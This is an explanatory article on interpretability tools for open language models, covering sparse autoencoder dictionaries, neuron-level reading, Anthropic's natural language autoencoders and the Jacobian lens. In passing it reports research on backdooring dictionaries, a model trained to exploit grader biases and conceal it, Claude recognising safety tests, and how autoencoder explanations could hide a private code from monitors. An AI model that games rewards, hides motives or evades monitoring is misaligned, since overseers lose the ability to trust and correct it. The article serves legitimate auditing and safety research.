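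To find out whether people could understand the features, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe 768 of them and rate each from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). About 10% were uninterpretable, and checking some of them by hand gave consistent results. The team showed GPT-4o only the 20 passages on which each feature was most active, so a feature could get a high rating even if it also activated more weakly on unrelated text, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

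### Loss recovered

Developers and outsiders often summarise a dictionary's effect on the model as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_base)

L_base is the prediction loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_ablated is the loss when the activation is removed altogether. For the Gemma 2 2B dictionary described earlier, the three losses are 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44:

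(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50 = 98.8%

The scale is generous because its 0% point, a loss of 12.44, is about what Gemma would get by guessing at random among its 256,000 possible tokens. A dictionary that raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.42 would still score 95%, although the model would be giving the correct token 38% less probability. The differences that matter to a user therefore fall within the last few points.

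### Coding with a dictionary in place

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, October 2026) studied how an attacker could tamper with a dictionary. For comparison, it also tested untouched dictionaries from three public sets: Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen-Scope, which Neuronpedia lists as Alibaba's own release of May 2026.

The test used 139 tasks from HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions that must pass a set of checks. The model read each task normally, but a dictionary's reconstruction replaced the activation at one layer from the last token of the prompt onwards, as the model wrote its answer. The team repeated this at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 67.6% of the tasks without a dictionary. With one in place, the median pass rate across layers was 20.1%.

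| Dictionary set | Chat model tested | Model the dictionaries were made for | Average active features | Loss recovered at three layers | Tasks passed, median across layers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 33–34 | 98.6%, 96.8%, 96.1% | 20.1% (0–68.3%) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | Chat | 116–139 | 98.8%, 99.3%, 94.7% | 66.2% (33.8–74.8%) |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B | Base | 100 | 21.5%, 63.8%, 76.8% | 63.7% (48.9–71.9%) |

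Llama Scope scored much higher than Qwen-Scope on loss recovered, but Llama programmed much worse with Llama Scope's dictionaries than Qwen did with Qwen-Scope's. The comparison is a little rough because the team measured loss recovered at only three layers per model and ran each test once. The effect on Llama's programming also ranged from no harm at the best layer to no problems solved at the worst.

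The two tests measure different things. Loss recovered is an average over single-token predictions, here in 128-token passages of web text, and the model always sees the true preceding text. When the model writes a program, it has to build on its own output, and one wrong token can break the whole function. If the dictionary caused an error in one token in a hundred, a hundred-token program would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

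Ahlers and colleagues used the Llama Scope dictionaries on the chat model, although the dictionaries were made for the base model. Zhengfu He and colleagues, who made them, had tried this on 4,000 chat histories, and it seemed to work. The larger layer-15 dictionary added 0.090 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.162 for the base model, and only the final-layer dictionaries did much worse. He's team warned against concluding that the dictionaries suited the chat model better, and thought chat text was probably just easier to handle. The coding results suggest that the warning was right.

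The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen dictionaries were also made for a base model and did far less damage. Llama Scope's low number of active features may also contribute. In the tampering experiments, the median pass rate for Llama rose to 33.8% after the team retrained the decoders on programs the chat model had written, so some of the damage probably came from a poor fit between dictionary and model.

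Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested another kind of transfer in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They set half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B to zero, a common way to make models cheaper to run. On the reduced models, the original dictionaries worked only slightly worse than newly trained ones. But the researchers judged this by reconstruction and similar scores, without having the models do any tasks, so their study does not resolve the problem that Llama Scope had with code.

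The drop in coding performance matters most to people who run a model on the reconstruction alone. Goodfire's steering method adds the error ε back, so the model behaves normally until someone changes a feature. An auditor who only reads features doesn't disturb the model. But the part of the activation that the dictionary misses evidently contains something Llama needs to write code, and the auditor won't find it in the list of features.

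### SAEBench

Several people who build dictionaries had already concluded that reconstruction was a poor guide to quality. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) published eight tests and ran them on more than 200 dictionaries. Some are the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Others measure whether a user can find a known concept in a few features, or change one attribute without changing others.

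One test looks for absorption, which happens because training rewards short lists of active features. Gupte and colleagues give the example of a feature that is supposed to activate on words beginning with S. It activates on most of them but fails on a few where a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor who relies on the general feature will miss these cases and can't detect the gap from its label or top passages.

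*SAEBench* also found that better scores on the usual measures do not reliably lead to better results in practice. "Matryoshka" dictionaries, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately than other designs. But they were much better at keeping concepts apart, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. The best dictionary depended on the task, so Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the results into a single number.

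Some of the tests are themselves unreliable, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, in which Chanin audited the benchmark he had helped to write. He repeated tests on the same dictionary with different random seeds, checked scores against artificial dictionaries whose true quality he knew, and checked whether scores differed between early and later stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them at all. One, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures whether deleting features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it is supposed to detect a profession. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether deleting the features for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. Ahlers and colleagues used both to judge whether tampering had harmed a dictionary,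 so their finding that these scores barely moved is weaker evidence than it seems that the dictionary was unharmed.

### Probes, random models and retraining

A dictionary can do well on a test and still be little better than a simpler method. In both Neuronpedia's text-classification comparison and Yu and Olson's protein study, a probe on dictionary features only slightly outperformed one on raw activations. That margin would seldom justify training a dictionary if the auditor already knows what to detect and has labelled examples.

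Comparing a dictionary with one trained on a random model is a harsher test. Researchers have trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights and got reconstruction scores and label ratings similar to those for trained models. Even a random network turns the word "head" into much the same numbers every time, so a dictionary can have a clear feature for "head" that reveals nothing about what the model has learned. Llama Scope's figure of 90% interpretable features would be more impressive if the figure for a randomised Llama were much lower. Simple word features will pass in both models, so the comparison is most useful for features that are supposed to represent something more abstract.

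A third worry is that two dictionaries for the same model may contain different features, as Jedryszek and Crook's retrained protein dictionaries often did. For language models, the Fudan team compared its TopK dictionaries with ones of the older design and found the two sets of features much more similar than chance would produce. Features also vary with dictionary size. The larger layer-15 dictionary has a feature for Brexit, while the smaller one has only a general feature for historical movements.

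Even the units in which a maker measures error can change the features a dictionary learns. Xiao and Wilson studied the final step, in which a model converts an activation into scores for each possible output. This step may amplify one direction a hundred times more than another. If a dictionary is trained on the amplified numbers, an error in the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second, so the dictionary represents the second poorly. In artificial data with known features, removing the amplification raised the match between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When they generated the data differently, removing it made the match worse. Makers of dictionaries for real models can't know which case applies to them, because nobody has a list of the true features.

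### Features for reasoning

A label can also overstate what a feature represents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features of the kind that other researchers had taken to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and picking the features that are much more active on the second. Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the top 100 features from each.

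The researchers then inserted a few words into ordinary web text, choosing for each feature the words that had activated it most. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. Adding "wait" to a recipe does not add any reasoning, so these features were at least partly responding to the words themselves.

They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, Gemini guessed what the feature detected, wrote texts that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased passages of real reasoning so that they no longer matched it. It had up to ten attempts to produce non-reasoning texts that activated the feature at more than half its maximum, and paraphrases that brought activation below 5%. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down"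 or to the formal tone of a textbook.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a direction that always appears, such as the one for "wait", and g is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. Even if the dictionary already has exactly the right directions, a penalty λ on the size of its entries z removes most of the varied part:

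E‖z₂,…,z_k‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

At u = 1, at most 48% of the varied part's energy survives. If the reasoning spreads over four times as many directions, u doubles and the limit falls to 5%. The cue is in one direction, so the penalty applies to it only once and it survives easily. This model is much simpler than real training, but it explains how a dictionary could separate reasoning from other text almost perfectly while keeping only the giveaway words.

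The test was so strict that it would probably find exceptions to most detectors, including useful ones, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single one. In their small steering experiment, strengthening three features left accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions the same or lower. This adds little evidence, because strong steering often damages a model whatever the feature represents. Still, it makes sense to test a "backtracking" feature from Goodfire's R1 dictionaries on ordinary text, such as a recipe, before relying on its label.

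### Why people still use dictionaries

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for dictionaries on practical tasks, and in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. But Google DeepMind also published Gemma Scope 2 that year, so it evidently still thought dictionaries were worth the computing time.

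The main argument for sparse autoencoders is still that they need no labels. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't collect examples of the problem, but can look through the features that are unusually active on the model's strange answers. If a feature suggests a cause, the auditor can test it by other means. Ma and colleagues recommend treating such features as hypotheses. Most of the criticisms above matter much less for this use, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent checking it.

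Features have also worked on some tasks. Ahlers and colleagues describe earlier research that found directions from a dictionary predicted when a model's code would be wrong. Steering with them corrected some faulty programs but broke others that had been correct. In Neuronpedia's comparison, the best single feature clearly beat the best single number in the activation, which helps someone who wants to look at only one thing. Karvonen and colleagues argue that performance on such tasks is the best evidence of a dictionary's worth. That seems right if the test also includes the simpler method.

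### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In October 2026 Goodfire, which had promoted dictionaries for two years, published an argument that people may not need them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes to read the model's own neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP. If aᵢ is its activation, the MLP adds

Σ aᵢwᵢ

to the residual stream, where each wᵢ is a fixed direction. A dictionary also adds up directions, but it has to learn them, and its sum is only approximate. The neurons' sum is exact, because it is what the model actually computes.

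Researchers had largely abandoned neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model from the 2010s, responded to cats and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. In early checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

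Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements on the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the negative examples were random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron. Passages about other ships would be a better test for a neuron about the Titanic.

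Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the original essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neither had seen the November paper when the magazine reported their views.

More specific objections came later. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the field began as a way to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which prompts the researchers used. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest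 model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left intact one expert that handles every token. With that expert included, its method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%.

Cammarata's main claim is about what each neuron does, not how many are active, so these figures don't refute it. But they make the practical prospects look less promising. Even by Goodfire's count, Qwen3.6 uses 320 expert neurons per layer for each token, compared with an average of about 33 to 139 features for the dictionaries in the coding test. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, an explanation of a whole answer may still be too long to read.

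Some independent support comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme, though Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" to the output in both cases. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on its inputs, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

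In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons for practical work on open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. If these results hold up, neurons have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as dictionaries but need no extra training.

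If outsiders could use neurons instead of dictionary features, anyone with the weights could start work immediately. Two auditors who mentioned neuron 2760 in layer 28 would be talking about the same thing, which is not true of features in two different dictionaries. Reconstruction error would not damage the model's code. A company could not withhold sensitive neurons as Goodfire withheld features, because every download of the model includes them. Third-party releases would consist mainly of descriptions, which researchers have already generated for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions can still be wrong, as with John, and outsiders would still be unable to study neurons in models with closed weights.

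### Checks before using a download

A user can rule out the worst problems in an afternoon. They should first check whether the dictionary was made for the base or the chat model, and for which layer. They should then measure the three losses on the kind of text they care about, and look at the rise from L_base to L_SAE as well as the percentage. Next, they should run the model on some real tasks with and without the reconstruction, at more than one layer if the release covers several. Ahlers and colleagues suggest similar comparisons on varied prompts. The user can also add the error ε back without changing any feature. The answers should then match the original model's, apart from rounding, and if they don't, the code has a mistake.

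Karvonen and colleagues provide software for running their tests on any dictionary, and a page for comparing the results with those of 200 other dictionaries. Chanin's audit gives users reason to skip the two tests he rejects and to repeat the rest with different seeds before trusting a small difference. To detect a known property, users can train a probe on the raw activations in minutes and see whether they need the dictionary.

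Each feature that an auditor intends to rely on needs its own test, which should insert the feature's typical words into unrelated text and paraphrase its typical passages. Ma and colleagues took about an hour on one data-centre graphics card to find 100 features and test them with inserted words, and another two hours for the paraphrases and counterexamples.

If a model has more than one public dictionary, the user can also look for the same feature in another and compare the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Llama Scope reports that among tens of thousands of random directions in a space the size of Llama's, no pair scored above about 0.1. But its features for wars, pandemics and other disasters all scored at least 0.28 with one another, so a score of 0.3 may only mean that two features have a similar subject.

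## Anthropic's activation-to-text models for Llama, Gemma and Qwen

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into English sentences, so nobody has to label numbered features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method and applied it mainly to Claude models. The researchers also released four NLAs for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each NLA is a pair of models, so the Hugging Face collection, kitft's *NLA Models*, has eight checkpoints (saved sets of weights).

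Anthropic's activation-to-text models let outsiders examine Llama, Gemma and Qwen with the method that Anthropic uses to check Claude before release. The models turn activations into sentences that are easy to read, but many of those sentences are false.

### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

Llama computes an activation h after layer 53 for the last token of a prompt. The first half of the NLA, the verbalizer, is a retrained copy of Llama. Its own prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector, with h, rescaled, in place of one token. The verbalizer then generates an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of Llama cut off after layer 53. It receives z, but not h or the original prompt, and converts z into a rebuilt activation ĥ.

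Training reduces the average error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖², where z ~ AV(h) and ĥ = AR(z).

AV is the activation verbalizer and AR the activation reconstructor. The team scales all activations to length 1 first, so only their direction counts.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense at this task because they were never trained to take a layer-53 activation in place of a word. The team therefore began by training both halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and guessed which four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

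The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that led to the most accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor improves at the same time by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores rose.

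The only test of an explanation is whether the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation. No step compares the explanation with the activation's meaning, since nobody knows what that is.

### What a score of 0.75 leaves out

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained, which dictionary makers also use:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the Claude NLAs' scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

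The released NLAs score about the same. Kitft's model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 for Qwen, and a copy of the larger Gemma's card, *nla gemma3 27b L41 av*, gives 0.763. The hosting company Featherless lists 0.80 for Llama on its page *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026). These scores come from the training text, half chat conversations and half web pages, so they may be slightly lower on new material.

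An FVE of 0.75 means that a quarter of the variation between activations was lost in translation into English, but it doesn't show what was lost. It covers one layer and one token at a time. It also depends on how much a model's activations vary. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the real and rebuilt activations. Suppose two NLAs both have an error of 0.2, which is a cosine of 0.9. If guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8 for one model and 0.4 for the other, their FVEs are 0.75 and 0.5, although the reconstructions are equally close. The most important limitation is that FVE doesn't measure whether the English text is true, because it only compares vectors.

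### The evidence from Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they could predict something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus rose from 83% to 86%. The team acknowledges that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results don't establish that an NLA reveals anything that couldn't be inferred from the text. The results do show that FVE is a poor guide to usefulness across models, since the Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks.

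In one case study, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to look for, and find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

In another case, a rigged calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each dictionary feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

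The team also used explanations to steer. Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference to the real activation:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z)

This worked about half the time, with Opus ending the poem on "mouse" or "house". In a second experiment, Opus had to give an odd number but could see from its instructions that even numbers were rewarded, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief that came before the choice. They also report that the behaviour was brittle and that they could not reproduce it through Claude's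 public interface.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading of the experiment. The difference Δ carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects Opus's choice, but not that the activation contains a belief about rewards.

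To find out whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so, Anthropic read explanations of its activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that the results would be the same if the activations merely encoded that a prompt looked artificial. That information would still help people who design tests, but it would not be evidence that Claude believed it was being watched.

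In the most demanding experiment, an auditing game, AI agents had to discover the motive behind a model's dozens of odd habits. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed biases in the models that grade AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including dictionaries. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but didn't help them find significantly more habits.

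All these results are for Claude, and the released NLAs differ in ways that could matter. The NLA that succeeded in the auditing game read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through, about where all four released NLAs read, often mentioned particular biases but missed the motive. The team had also built the successful NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about the motive. An outsider who is suspicious of a modified version of Llama can either train a new NLA from that version or use the released one and hope it transfers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of a model but did not study it carefully.

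### False text with a good score

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can be wrong but still distinctive enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation from it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a version of this. Let π be a rule that consistently swaps words, such as "rabbit" and "mouse". Apply π to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads:

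AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt activations and the FVE are unchanged, but a person now reads "mouse" wherever the text used to say "rabbit". No reconstruction score, however high, can rule out this kind of substitution.

The proof shows only what is possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in practice by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for Qwen and the smaller Gemma with reconstructors that had not trained alongside their verbalizers. The tests showed no sign of a private code for Qwen, but Gemma's own reconstructor did work better on its verbalizer's text than an outside reconstructor did.

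Invented details are a much bigger problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested all four released NLAs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In one example, a text gave a singer's stage name and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's explanation correctly referred to someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

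The team measured usefulness and truth separately. A language model that saw only the explanation answered questions about the original text and chose its true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text.

| Released NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
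|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The first two results are close to what Anthropic reported for Claude, which suggests that the released NLAs are about as informative as the ones for Claude. The true share of false claims is probably lower than the last column shows, because a correct report that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. But much of what the NLAs invent is detail that can't be explained as a plan, such as a singer's name.

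Anthropic had found the same weakness when it checked Opus 4.6, and some ways to cope with it. Claims were more often right if they were about a text's general theme rather than its details, or if they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The announcement therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by other means.

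Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and the open model Apertus, unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the score. Evidently, training an NLA for longer does not reliably make it more truthful.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a likely reason in the Qwen NLA by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. The method misses a lot, and detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain. But the reconstruction also survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Training would therefore do little to correct a detail that hardly affects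 the score.

An auditor usually has the transcript and can check details there. The important question is whether the explanations help someone choose between competing accounts of what the model is doing. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and several fluent rivals that changed one or two claims, then had a language model rank them. The result is a gain over chance,

gain = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

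where s is the ranking score and s₀ is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation. With the NLA's text, the gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it was between 92% and 100%. Separate tests on Qwen showed that the explanations were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74%.

Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a transcript can't settle. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the NLAs' explanations never mentioned the hint.

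Results from a newer Qwen model are more encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, written within Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA had brought out information that Qwen had picked up but could not report when asked. However, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model may not need the NLA for such questions.

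An outside auditor can therefore use a released NLA, like a feature dictionary, as a source of ideas to test. An NLA can also miss obvious content. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the NLA's explanations showed less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed, apparently because none of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

### Getting access, and training one at home

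Running the 70-billion-parameter Llama NLA requires powerful hardware, so most people will find it easier to use Neuronpedia's hosted version. Lin and Chanin offer the NLAs for Llama and the larger Gemma there through a web page and a programming interface. Visitors can edit either side of a conversation and see how the explanations change. The interface allows 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. The smaller Gemma and Qwen NLAs are not on the service, but they need much less memory. The Qwen verbalizer has the most downloads, with about 2,450 on kitft's page compared with 90 for Llama's.

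An NLA works only for the model it was trained on and that model's close relatives, so anyone who wants to study a newer model has to train a new NLA. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 data-centre graphics cards. Anthropic published its training code, and outsiders have used or adapted it for other Qwen models.

ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reports a score of 53% after the warm start and about 78% after 800 steps of reinforcement learning, on text kept out of training. The maker published versions from several stages and guesses that the one from step 300, with a score of 75.6%, is the most useful. Bazzani and Mossing give some support to stopping early. In their experiments, every ability improved over the first 100 steps, but the NLA later got worse at revealing the period of a book or the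 method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

A much smaller project shows that the score can be misleading. AlexWortega, in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, spent about $22 on warm-start explanations from a DeepSeek model and reached 0.353. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward raised the score to 0.40, but the verbalizer began using a fixed template, with openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations". The reconstructor learned to use this template, but the text was useless to a reader. Adding a second reward, for explanations that match their own activation better than other activations, gave lower scores of 0.36 to 0.38 but kept the text readable.

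| Target model | Layer | Maker | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | Anthropic | 0.752, on training text |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | Anthropic | 0.75–0.80, the range Lek and colleagues give for the release |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | Anthropic | 0.763, on training text |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | Anthropic | 0.80, on training text |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42 | ceselder | about 0.78, on new text |
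| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | AlexWortega | 0.35–0.38 with readable text, on new text |

As ceselder warns, these figures should not be used to rank the NLAs, because the baseline differs between models. Reported scores can also differ for the same NLA. AlexWortega gives 0.375 for Anthropic's Qwen2.5 release, half the figure on its model card, and does not explain the difference.

Lek and colleagues propose a deeper change to the training. For activations of length 1, the smallest possible error after reading an explanation is

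2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right still average to zero. The error stays at 2, and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the explanation for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy leaves it unclear whether the activation points up or right, "horizontal" settles the matter. Compared with their own standard retrainings, unsupported claims fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 77.8% to 60.8% for the smaller Gemma, with similar overall usefulness. Most claims were still unsupported.

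Bazzani and Mossing addressed the problem more directly by using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague. The reward also can't be applied to claims about the model's reasoning that nobody can check.

### What a rival gains by publishing

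Anthropic says it released the models to support further development and give other researchers practical experience with NLAs. The release has also helped Anthropic, because outsiders cannot run the private Claude versions but can test the method on Qwen, Gemma and Llama. By October 2026 they had measured the rate of unsupported claims, traced the reconstruction score to the gist of the text, and proved that no such score can certify what a reader will learn. Anthropic has a strong interest in these faults because it still uses NLAs in its audits, including the one for Opus 4.8. It could also try Flow-NLA or AlexWortega's second reward on Claude.

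Anthropic gave up little by releasing the models. The release exposed no Claude weights, and the target models were already public, each with a licence that sets the terms for its NLA. The main risk was to the method's reputation. The announcement presented NLAs as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read such descriptions will treat an explanation as testimony. Publishing working versions at least let critics show how often the explanations are wrong.

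Anthropic's announcement mentions no involvement by Meta, Google or Alibaba. The tests and retrainings described here came from universities, IBM, the software company StackOne, individual researchers and people connected with Anthropic, not from the three developers. The developers may have views they haven't published in research papers. Each could probably make a better NLA for its own model than Anthropic did, because it has the original training data and knows which behaviours it meant to train.

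## The Jacobian lens and its many home-made copies

Two months after releasing its NLAs, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes far fewer resources to make than an NLA. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports experiments on Claude, and released the code. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented the work to general readers on 6 July.

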